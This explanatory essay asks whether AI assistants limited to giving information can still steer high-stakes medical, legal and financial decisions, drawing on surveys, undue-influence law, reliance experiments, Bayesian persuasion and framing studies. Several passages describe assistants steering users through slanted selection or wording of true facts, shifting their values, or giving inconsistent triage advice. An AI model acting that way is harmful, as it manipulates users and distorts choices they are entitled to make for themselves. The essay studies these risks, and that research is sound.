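# Whether AI assistants limited to providing information can unduly influence high-stakes decisions

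## What is an AI assistant that only provides information?

An information-only AI assistant is one that its developers intend to provide facts, options and evidence, but not to tell the user what to do. AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are computer systems that answer questions conversationally in ordinary language. People use them to write code and draft letters, and also to ask about lab results, leases and pensions. Many developers have tried to limit their assistants to providing information on health, law and money, leaving advice to doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. Plausibly, someone who receives only information still makes up their own mind. The restriction matters most for high-stakes decisions, where a bad outcome is serious or hard to reverse, such as refusing a treatment or settling a lawsuit.

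These assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text. The model splits the user's question into small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. People then grade or compare sample answers, and developers train the model further to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Many assistants also search the web or read documents the user supplies, which gives the model more text to work from.

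OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explains that models "are not explicitly programmed" but learn from data. An instruction to give only information therefore makes some kinds of sentence more likely and others less likely, but does not strictly separate facts from advice. The model composes each answer instead of retrieving a ready-made neutral summary, so the choice, order and wording of facts depend on its training, the developer's instructions and how the user phrased the question.

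### From a fact to tailored advice

Consider a roofer of 58 with a small hernia in the groin, a bulge where tissue pushes through a weak spot in the muscle. A surgeon has offered to repair it now. The alternative is to wait and see whether it gets worse. The evening before the appointment the roofer asks an assistant about it, and the reply might contain any of these:

1. A fact: "Waiting carries a small risk that a loop of bowel becomes trapped, which needs an emergency operation."
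2. A comparison of options: "Surgery removes the bulge but can leave lasting pain. Waiting avoids an operation for now, but the hernia will not heal by itself."
3. A recommendation: "Surgery is the better choice for this kind of hernia."
4. Tailored advice: "With a healthy heart and a job that involves heavy lifting, you should have the repair this winter."

Information consists of facts and comparisons, which are true or false regardless of what the patient wants. A recommendation is a claim that the patient should take a particular option. It always involves a value judgement, because choosing the better option here means weighing a small chance of an emergency against a small chance of chronic pain, and two people with identical hernias may weigh those differently. Tailored advice is a recommendation fitted to one person's circumstances, and people often need a licence to give it in medicine,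 law and finance.

Real answers don't always fit into one category. For example, "most patients in your position choose surgery" is a factual claim that a researcher could check against hospital records. But the words "in your position" apply it to this patient, and there is little reason to mention other people's choices to someone facing the same choice except as a hint. The roofer would almost certainly hear a recommendation, even though the sentence doesn't state one. A conditional works in much the same way. "For people who lift heavy loads at work, surgeons generally advise repair" is a general statement about surgeons, but the roofer only has to think "I lift heavy loads at work" to take it as advice.

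Information can be hard to separate from advice, as OpenAI's own example shows. In a 2024 first draft of the rules for its models, since revised, OpenAI told the assistant to "equip the user with information without providing regulated advice". In the example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marked "You have orthostatic hypotension" as the wrong answer. The approved answer says that dizziness has many possible causes, names orthostatic hypotension (a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing) as the typical one, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. This answer is better because it acknowledges uncertainty and names the circumstances in which the likely explanation might be wrong. Still, most readers would believe the same thing about their blood pressure after reading either answer, and the approved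 one contains two recommendations.

Personal data can turn general recommendations into tailored advice. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (May 2026) compares two sample replies to a request for a plan to save a little more. Without access to the user's bank accounts, the assistant gave general tips, such as cutting takeaway meals from five a week to two and waiting 48 hours before larger purchases. These are already recommendations, though they would suit almost anybody. With the accounts connected, the assistant used a $110,000 salary and three months of spending to propose monthly caps of $450 on dining and $300 on shopping, and an automatic transfer of $500 into savings. This is tailored advice in the ordinary sense, yet the same announcement describes the product as "not a replacement for professional financial advice". The two need not conflict legally, since household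 budgeting advice does not usually require a licence, but a user planning next month's spending is unlikely to distinguish it from professional financial advice.

Medicine is moving in the same direction. Since July 2026, American users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. In one of its illustrations, the user has missed a workout, and the assistant draws on their activity data to suggest walking briskly for 25 minutes after dinner. If the roofer connects a file that lists a heart condition, even a plain account of the risks of anaesthesia becomes specific to the roofer.

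### Where the restriction comes from

People held information-only roles long before AI assistants existed. Governments license doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers so that people who give tailored advice have shown some competence and are accountable for the result. The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, made a related argument in a notice about Morga (2026), *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance*. It said that planners have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests, and that AI cannot fulfil this duty because it lacks a complete understanding of the person's finances, goals and circumstances. That reason is weaker when people connect their financial accounts to the assistant. Accountability seems the stronger reason, since a planner who betrays a client can lose their certification.

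A more flattering model for such an assistant is the counsellor in an informative role, who sets out the facts and leaves the client to choose according to their own values. Genetic counsellors have traditionally worked this way, explaining what a test can reveal without saying whether to take it.

Companies also have to consider liability. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026), ChatGPT's medical-records feature went live one day after a lawsuit sought to block it. A firm facing such a lawsuit has an obvious interest in describing its product as a source of information, whether or not that description helps users.

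### How many people ask

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults used an assistant in late June, compared with 49% in February. In the same June survey of 3,488 adults, 34% said they use one for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use one to try to find out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to look for information about treatments, as the roofer did, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Health use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Among adults who use assistants for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% call it somewhat helpful.

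KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health-policy organisation, found almost the same total, 32% over the past year. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the company's own survey, in which three in five American adults had used AI tools for their health within three months. One third is the safer estimate because two independent polls closely agree on it. More adults still turn to professionals. PBS, drawing on KFF's polling, reported that about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 from AI.

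In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about healthcare each day. By July, it reported that more than 300 million people asked health-related questions each week. These counts include questions about insurance paperwork and sleep routines as well as surgery, so they are a better measure of overall use than of how many people are making high-stakes decisions.

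Fewer people report using AI assistants for financial or legal questions. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investment and similar topics. In the United States, three-quarters of adults sought financial guidance in the past year. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a 2026 Gallup study by Kemp, found that 18% of them had used AI tools, which is between 13% and 14% of all adults. Only 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so many people are evidently consulting a source they do not much trust.

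The best evidence on the use of AI assistants for legal problems is British. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of those 1,428 (16.3%) had used an assistant for help with the dispute. The researchers recruited respondents through an online panel, whose members may adopt such tools more readily than the general public. Only 6% of the 233 relied on the assistant alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources of help.

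Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimated how often people want to be told what to do rather than given information. The company ran an automatic classifier over about 639,000 conversations and counted those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for objective information or general opinion. Roughly 6% qualified, or some 38,000 conversations. Health and wellness made up 27% of these and personal finance 11%, and the questions included medication doses, credit card debt and immigration routes. By contrast, the economist David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's research on usage, told Marketplace (2025) that the biggest use of ChatGPT was "practical guidance", by which he meant personally tailored advice and instructions. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions, as Deming's category includes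 things like workout plans.

Even if few conversations include explicit requests for advice, the others may still be consequential. In early results that Anthropic published, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. People were most likely to delegate such tasks when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

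Real questions are often hard to classify as requests for information or for advice, so any count of them is uncertain. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) printed some queries that its respondents had shared. The buyer of a faulty electric car requested information ("What are my rights?"), while a tenant about to lose a deposit requested advice ("What do i do?"). One person going through a divorce told the assistant to act as a senior family solicitor and "strategic divorce advisor". Another asked where they stood under the Equality Act and whether an employer could withdraw a job offer. These questions were only about the law, but the person had a decision to make and was plainly worried about it.

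### Two views of the restriction

Those who favour the information-only role argue that withholding advice leaves the choice with the user. A recommendation gives the user a conclusion to adopt, while facts and comparisons leave the user to reach one using their own values. The roofer knows far better than any assistant how much a month without wages would hurt, or how frightening an operation is. The 2024 draft from OpenAI gave the aim as "to inform, not influence", and specialists have often endorsed a similar approach. Taha Choukhmane, a professor at MIT's business school, told Morga that he would encourage people to use AI "to explain and define", for instance to learn how a mutual fund differs from an index fund. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that a good time to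 consult a model is just before or just after seeing a doctor, and that he sees "no downsides to better understanding your health".

Both men have in mind a person who then consults somebody else. Many people do, but Anthropic also found people who told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. They have no adviser to turn to afterwards, so an answer that only provides information leaves them to finish the reasoning alone.

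Critics of the restriction argue that it hides influence without removing it. A 200-word reply leaves out most of the facts about hernias, and the choice of what to include may sway the roofer just as a recommendation would. If the assistant openly recommends an option, the roofer can ask for its reasons, raise them with the surgeon and reject them, but a slanted selection of facts contains no stated recommendation or reasons to reject.

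Riddle reports a case described by Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, in which two people consulted an assistant about the same life-threatening medical scenario. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the assistant directed that person to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay at home. Because the assistant told both people what to do, the case is not direct evidence about an assistant that gives only information. Such an assistant might instead have given the first person a list of causes headed by bleeding in the brain and the second a list headed by tension and dehydration, and neither would have seen the other's list.

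Experiments can address part of this disagreement. If withholding advice leaves the choice with the user, two accurate answers that differ only in wording or order should lead the roofer to the same decision. If the assistant still influences users without their noticing, their decisions will change with the wording, and they will still believe they decided unaided. Such influence need not be bad. A clear account of the risks might lead a patient to forgo an unnecessary operation, and most patients would welcome that influence.

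## When does influence on a decision become undue?

Suppose the roofer with the hernia plans to put off surgery, and asks an assistant about it the evening before seeing the surgeon. The answer opens with four sentences on the risks of waiting, which are trapped bowel and emergency surgery. It mentions lasting pain, a risk of the operation, only in half a sentence at the end. By morning the roofer wants the operation. Every statement in the answer was true and none was a recommendation, but the answer changed the roofer's decision. Whether that influence was undue depends on the standard, and lawyers, research ethicists and philosophers have proposed quite different ones.

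### Trust and free will in the courts

English judges developed the doctrine of undue influence to set aside gifts and contracts that one person had improperly obtained from another. Its leading modern statement, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), dealt with wives who had pledged their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's survey of the case law, still places it among the most prominent authorities. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls held that influence is undue when the consent it produces cannot fairly count as "the expression of a person's free will", and he thought a more precise definition impossible.

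Threats and other improper pressure are obvious forms of undue influence. It can also arise when one person comes to trust or depend on another, who then takes unfair advantage. The stronger party need not do any persuading, since someone who trusts an adviser enough may agree to whatever the adviser proposes. The bargain need not be a bad one either, because the court examines how the person came to agree to it. Someone may take outside advice, fully understand a large gift they are making, and still be acting under another's influence. An AI assistant may therefore need to do more than supply the facts to leave the choice with the user.

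Courts presume that a medical adviser has influence over a patient, and no evidence can rebut that presumption. But they presume that the adviser abused that influence only when something about the transaction calls for an explanation, as when a gift is too large for friendship to account for. Without that requirement, Lord Nicholls pointed out, a patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fees would look suspicious.

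Judges with the same facts can disagree about whether influence was undue. In *Re T* (1992), a young woman who was 34 weeks pregnant was in hospital after a road accident, with suspected pneumonia. After time alone with her mother, a fervent Jehovah's Witness, she told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion, which nobody had yet suggested. The trial judge found that the mother's beliefs and the daughter's wish to please her had contributed to the refusal, but had not "sapped her will and destroyed her volition". The Court of Appeal thought the mother's influence was strong enough to invalidate the refusal. Neither court could learn what the mother had said, because the daughter was never able to tell them and the mother chose not to give evidence, whereas a conversation with an assistant leaves a transcript.

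The roofer has a weak case under the courts' standard because nobody made threats or took advantage, unless the company behind the assistant earned a commission from the surgeon. Judges developed the doctrine to stop people from abusing one another's trust, so it fits poorly when a one-sided answer benefits no one. Its attention to trust is still useful here, and so is its principle that whether an influence is undue does not depend on whether the final choice was sensible.

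### Improper offers and exploited weaknesses

The Belmont Report (1979), which sets out ethical principles for American research on people, requires a volunteer's consent to be free of coercion and undue influence. Coercion means a threat of harm, and undue influence means an excessive or improper offer, such as a payment so large that a poor volunteer overlooks the risks. The Belmont Report acknowledges that no sharp line separates justified persuasion from undue influence, and that an offer most people could weigh calmly may be undue for someone vulnerable.

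The definition does not cover the roofer's case, because an assistant that describes a hernia offers no reward. The remark about vulnerability does apply, because four sentences on trapped bowel that would not disturb a surgeon might well frighten a patient reading them alone late at night.

Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, ask whether language models might exert undue influence on families. They imagine Emily, an 11-year-old gymnast with a curved spine, whose surgeons recommend an operation to fuse part of it. Her father agrees, her mother prefers to continue with a brace, and Emily is torn. Over several weeks, the hospital's assistant answers the family's questions. The mother uses it to learn what happens when a worsening curve goes untreated, and it connects Emily with stories from young people who had the operation. The family chooses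 surgery. Allen and colleagues present the case as an example of what such a system could offer, and it may well be one. But they mention no stories from children who kept the brace, and a family that had heard some might have chosen otherwise. With or without those stories, nobody made Emily an improper offer, so neither version would count as undue influence under the Belmont definition.

Philosophers who write about manipulation usually focus on how an influence works. One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal message would, while another holds that it works through a person's reasoning but exploits a weakness in it, such as the tendency to think an event likely because it is easy to picture. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes a manipulator as someone who tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator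 considers their ideal condition.

The roofer read the answer and thought about it, so it did not bypass reason. Exploitation fits better, since four vivid sentences can make a rare emergency feel probable, but it is unclear who exploited the roofer. Noggle's manipulator acts with intent, and the engineers who trained the model may have had no view on hernias. Without the requirement of intent, the account would count too much as manipulation, because every answer has to put something first, and so does every doctor. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) makes this point about language models and medical consent. A vivid passage on trapped bowel might also correct a patient who had thought a hernia trivial. Determining whether the answer distorted or corrected the roofer's view requires finding out what the roofer now believes.

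That is a reason to judge influence partly by its results. On an outcome standard, an answer distorts a decision if it leaves the person with false beliefs that matter to the choice, or with a choice that does not fit what the person cares about. Anthropic has searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for distortions of roughly this kind. In the roofer's case, we can compare how likely the roofer now thinks an emergency is with surgical records, and ask whether the operation still appeals when the roofer remembers that the main goal was to avoid a month without wages.

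Researchers can test answers to such questions, a large advantage over asking whether somebody's will was free. But a standard based only on outcomes would excuse an assistant that frightened people into choices that happened to suit them. A judge would not excuse it, and that seems right, because the same fear may push the next patient into a choice that doesn't suit them.

### Is it harmful to depend on an assistant?

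Allen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by two of them, Wilkinson and Levy, argue that getting more help with a choice does not make it less the person's own. Sensible house buyers, for example, search property websites, talk to relatives who have bought before and pay for legal advice, rather than relying on one conversation with the estate agent. The formal process of medical consent, by contrast, centres on a single conversation with a doctor, though in practice patients consult whomever they can.

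Wilkinson and Levy call their alternative "scaffolded autonomy". They argue that most people cannot work out unaided what their values imply in an unfamiliar situation, so the people and tools that help them are part of what makes the choice autonomous. A roofer who values independence may need a conversation to discover whether that means staying out of hospital or being able to lift a bag of tiles without worrying. Allen and colleagues add that such help would still have practical benefits even for someone who rejects this theory of autonomy.

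Another worry is that people who rely on assistants will lose the ability to manage without them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates made the same complaint about writing, saying it would weaken memory, but the benefits of writing have since far outweighed that loss. The comparison is a little generous to assistants, because their answers can vary from user to user, while a book contains the same words for every reader. Access to expertise may also inflate people's sense of their own understanding. Allen and colleagues cite research in which people rated their understanding of a subject more highly when they believed that experts understood it and that they could access that knowledge.

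Still, the main argument is persuasive. Relying on a source is not harmful in itself, and whether it is wise depends on when the source deserves deference. Human advisers are not a neutral baseline either. Small gifts from drug companies can affect what doctors prescribe, and even a single surgeon may vary markedly in which risks they mention. The danger is that an assistant meant to help the roofer clarify values could instead steer the decision, because the order and wording of its questions could suggest how much pain to accept to avoid a given risk. The roofer would then leave with clear priorities that came from the questions. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and suggest that an assistant should present several ways of weighing the values and ask patients to explain their own reasoning.

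### How far does an answer move people?

Distinguishing support from steering requires measuring influence, and people's own reports are a poor measure of it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to give to charity after chatting with a language model, chatting with a human adviser, or receiving no advice. Participants found the model more convincing than the human, but final donations did not differ between the three groups.

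Psychologists therefore compare what people say before and after they receive advice. For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a patient puts the chance of lasting pain after surgery at 20%, reads that it is 10% and settles on 12%, the estimate has moved 8 of the 10 percentage points towards the figure they read, which gives that figure a weight of 0.8. The weight is 0 if the patient ignores the figure and 1 if they adopt it.

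People often give advice too little weight. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, showed them other students' guesses and let them revise, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average, the students moved 27% of the way toward the other guess, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than halfway. When two people are about equally knowledgeable, their errors partly cancel, so averaging their estimates usually improves accuracy. In Yaniv's sample question, a student first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then sees a guess of 1830. The midpoint is within two years of the true date, 1869, whereas moving 27% of the way would give 1885.

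Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, people may well give more weight to an assistant that supplies several paragraphs of reasons than to a stranger who gives only a number. In an earlier study cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), general practitioners gave AI assessments of cancer risk a mean weight of about 0.54, twice the students' figure. The comparison is hardly fair, though, because the doctors were judging cancer risk and the students were guessing dates.

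An average weight can hide very different behaviour. In Himmelstein and Budescu's (2022) model, a person may decline the advice, adopt it completely or compromise. A mean of 0.5 could therefore describe a hundred patients who all moved halfway towards the advice, or fifty who adopted it unquestioningly and fifty who ignored it. The formula also divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so it cannot measure the effect of an answer that only makes someone surer of what they already thought.

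A changed estimate also does not always change a decision. A patient who would accept surgery at any risk of lasting pain below 15% will choose differently after moving from 20% to 12%, but a patient whose limit is 25% would accept it at either estimate. Most importantly, the weight measures how far people moved, not whether they should have. A weight of 0.8 would help the patient if the true risk were 10% but harm them if it were 30%.

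### Do people follow the assistant at the right times?

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can better measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates for experiments in which people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer, among those who began wrong when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their right answer, among those who began right when the AI was wrong. Perfect judgement would score 1 on both. The rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

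Imagine 60 users who each disagree with an assistant about a factual question, such as whether a hernia can heal by itself:

| Starting point | Ended right | Ended wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 users wrong, assistant right | 30 switched | 10 kept their answer | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| 20 users right, assistant wrong | 8 held firm | 12 switched | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |

The assistant helped on average, raising the number of users with the right answer from 20 to 38. Yet 12 of the 20 who were right at first gave up their answer, which is over-reliance. When the assistant disagreed with them, users switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong, so they barely distinguished its good answers from its bad ones. They gained overall only because the assistant was right in two-thirds of the disagreements. If it had been right in only 20 of the 60, the same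 switching rates would have corrected 15 people and misled 24. The assistant is more often wrong about unusual conditions, so someone who has one could easily be more likely to be misled than corrected.

Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. When participants were initially wrong and the advice was right, they switched 29.59% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were initially right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 71.87% of the time (relative self-reliance) and switched the other 28.13%. They switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones, so their high self-reliance looks more like general stubbornness than the ability to recognise wrong advice that Schemmer and colleagues inferred from it. When the system also highlighted the words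 behind its verdict, relative AI reliance was 38.87% and relative self-reliance 69.45%, a modest improvement in telling right advice from wrong. Even then, participants did not do significantly better with the AI than without it.

People can make more appropriate decisions overall without getting better at catching an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. A designer who looked only at the overall share would have called the explanations a success, even though they would not have made a patient who received a wrong answer any safer.

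Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies measured whether the final decision was right, but not whether people had changed their minds for the better. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the technology's dominance over the user was beneficial or harmful. Some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but these counts alone cannot distinguish good reliance from bad. Participants in 20 of the studies were novices or crowd workers, often doing tasks in which they had no stake. A frightened patient might check an AI's answer more carefully, or hold on to it more firmly, than someone paid 12 cents for each hotel review they judge correctly.

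### What if there is no correct answer?

There may be no single correct answer to whether this roofer should have surgery, even though whether a hernia can heal by itself is a matter of fact. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral decisions, and notes that earlier research has mostly examined accuracy, explanations and trust. Without a correct answer, nobody can sort users into those who began right and those who began wrong, so neither rate is meaningful.

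One response is to test how stable the recommendation is. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ask a model the same question repeatedly, swap the order of the options, add plausible details and then ask about related situations. If a model changes its recommendation about surgery because the question lists waiting first, there is no reason to rely on it. There is more reason if the recommendation stays the same when details are added, such as a job with heavy lifting. On questions where the models' recommendations were more stable, independent respondents also tended to agree more with one another.

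This is a sensible check, but a model that favoured surgery for everybody would pass it. A model's own preference is also a poor guide to its effect on users. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports that its model, when given the charity decision directly, gave away the full £97 in all 20 queries, yet the people it advised gave no more than those who had no advice.

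Researchers can assess a user's decision by comparing it with the user's values. For example, before a roofer consults an assistant about whether to have an operation, they ask how much lasting pain, lost wages, a possible emergency and the operation itself matter to the roofer. They work out which option those answers favour, and later check whether the roofer chose it. They can repeat this with many patients and measure agreement between values and choices as the share who chose the option their answers favoured.

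Suppose that 100 patients must choose between having surgery and waiting, and that 60 care most about avoiding an operation and its after-effects, while 40 care most about avoiding an emergency. Without help, 45 of the 60 wait and 25 of the 40 have surgery, so 70 patients make the choice that matches their priority, and 40 operations take place. With an assistant, 54 of the 60 wait and 36 of the 40 have surgery, so 90 patients make the matching choice, and 42 operations take place. The assistant helped 20 more patients choose what they wanted, but anyone who counted only operations would conclude that it had made almost no difference.

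Allen and colleagues warn that a difference in treatment choices between patients with and without an assistant does not prove steering, since effective help should change some decisions. They would check whether patients' choices match their values, and also whether patients stand by the decision when they reconsider it, how much they remember, whether they feel the choice was theirs, and whether they can explain it in terms of their own priorities.

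All this assumes that people's values stay stable long enough to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus. When participants then gave advice on the dilemmas they had discussed, they used language from their own model's messages. An assistant might therefore raise the agreement score by changing a person's values instead of improving their choice. Recording the values beforehand reduces this risk, and asking again a few weeks later reduces it further, because a temporary shift should have worn off by then.

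Someone who had no view on lasting pain until the conversation prompted one is a harder case. People form some of their values while choosing, and the roofer's earlier answers deserve no special weight if the roofer had barely thought about them. The best evidence may then be whether the roofer sticks with the decision after hearing a fair case for the other option.

### A working test

Influence is undue when an answer changes a decision by weakening the person's judgement, whether through a false belief, a slanted selection or wording of facts, or unearned confidence in the source. It can be unintentional, and a large effect alone does not prove it. If a question has a correct answer, the warning sign is that people accept wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. For other questions, the warning sign is that people's choices move away from values they held beforehand and still hold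 on reflection.

A researcher could check whether the influence on the roofer was undue by having the roofer read about both risks again, at equal length and with the best available figures. If the operation still seems right to the roofer, the assistant taught the roofer something worth knowing. If the roofer goes back to waiting, the influence was undue, because the decision had depended on which risk the assistant gave four sentences.

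## Can accurate information steer a choice without a recommendation?

Accurate information can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows that its supplier wants a particular result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with a model in which one party decides what another will learn. In its main example, a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the results honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation to maximize convictions, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

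### An honest summary that doubles the number of operations

The same numbers can describe a medical decision. Suppose an operation helps 30 of every 100 patients with some condition, and a set of tests can identify those 30 in advance. Each patient will accept the operation if the chance of benefit is at least 50%. Without test results, each patient's chance is 30%, so nobody accepts. If the clinic gives every patient the full result, the 30 who will benefit accept.

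Now suppose the clinic earns money from each operation and reduces every patient's results to one word, "favourable" or "unfavourable". It tells patients the rule it follows. All 30 patients who would benefit get "favourable", and so do 3 in 7 of the 70 who would not, which makes another 30. A patient who reads "favourable" can work out the chance of benefit using Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

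chance of benefit given "favourable" = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so all 60 accept. The other 40 read "unfavourable", conclude correctly that the operation would not help them, and decline.

| What 100 patients read | Have the operation | Benefit from it | Have it needlessly | Miss an operation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
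| The full test result | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The one-word summary | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the last row, sixty patients correctly believe they have a 50% chance of benefit, and forty correctly believe they have none. Their beliefs average 30%, the figure they started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that rational updating fixes only this average, so the clinic can choose how beliefs are spread around it. The clinic does best by bringing as many patients as possible exactly to the point of accepting, because confidence beyond that point wouldn't change their decision.

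The patients gain nothing from the summary. A 50% threshold implies that they consider a needless operation exactly as bad as a missed one, so outcomes can be compared by counting how many patients get the right treatment. With no information, 70 of the 100 do, because 70 were right to avoid surgery. The number is still 70 with the summary, but would be 100 with the full result.

The clinic's influence depends on how much convincing patients need. If a share p of patients would benefit, and each patient accepts only when the probability of benefiting is at least t, where t is larger than p, the clinic can get at most p ÷ t of them to accept. With a threshold of 50%, the maximum is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. With a threshold of 90%, it is a third, barely more than full disclosure produces. This kind of steering therefore works best on people who were already close to agreeing.

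The result depends on strong assumptions. The patients must know that 30% benefit, know the clinic's rule, update correctly, have no other source of information and accept when the odds are exactly even. The clinic must stick to its rule and report the outcome truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this last assumption with cases where the law or a public register enforces it, such as the duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. They also prove that no other way of communicating would give the sender a better result, so 60% is the maximum as long as patients reason perfectly.

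An AI assistant meets only some of these conditions. A model that habitually stressed the benefits of surgery would do so across many conversations, much like following a fixed rule, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not anyone intended the habit. But users do not know the rule. A patient who took "favourable" at face value might put the chance of benefit at 90%. If they would accept surgery only when that chance was at least 80%, they would then have an operation they should have refused by their own standard. The ceiling also disappears, because a clinic could call every result favourable and trusting patients would still agree.

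The trusting patient's decision is plainly distorted because it depends on a false belief. The perfect reasoner is a harder case. But 30 of the 60 who accepted would change their minds if they read the full result, so the one-word summary fails the test proposed for the roofer, that a decision should not change when the person gets a fuller account of the same facts.

### The same numbers in different words

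Real patients rarely calculate like this, and a change of wording can alter what they choose. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients would survive and others how many would die:

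| Of 100 people treated | During treatment | By one year | By five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, survival wording | 90 survive | 68 survive | 34 survive |
| Surgery, mortality wording | 10 die | 32 have died | 66 have died |
| Radiation, survival wording | 100 survive | 77 survive | 22 survive |
| Radiation, mortality wording | 0 die | 23 have died | 78 have died |

Surgery is more dangerous at first but better after five years. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of the original participants chose surgery when they read about survival and 58% when they read about mortality. The physicians also chose it less often when they read about mortality, though they presumably knew that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths. McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors.

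This experiment alone shows that wording influenced people's choices, but not who chose badly. Radiation is a reasonable choice for someone who dreads dying on the operating table, and surgery is reasonable for someone who wants the best chance of being alive in five years. If the two groups had similar values to begin with, about one person in six chose differently because of the wording. The experiment cannot show whether the survival wording falsely reassured those people or the mortality wording scared them.

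Macchi and Zulato found evidence that the mortality wording confused many readers. The figures are cumulative, so the 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment, but some people add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. In a first experiment with 150 Italian students, 81.3% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20.0% under the mortality wording, with a clear gap even among students of statistics. The researchers then rewrote the death figures so that they could be added correctly: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The framing effect disappeared in this version, with 73.3% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 71.1% under the mortality wording.

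In a third experiment, 430 people all read outcomes described as deaths and explained their choices. Of those given the original cumulative figures, 117 chose radiation, and 53 of them cited its long-term benefit. Radiation has no long-term benefit in this problem, since 78 of 100 patients die within five years, compared with 66 after surgery. This is distortion, because accurate numbers left people with a false belief that determined their choice.

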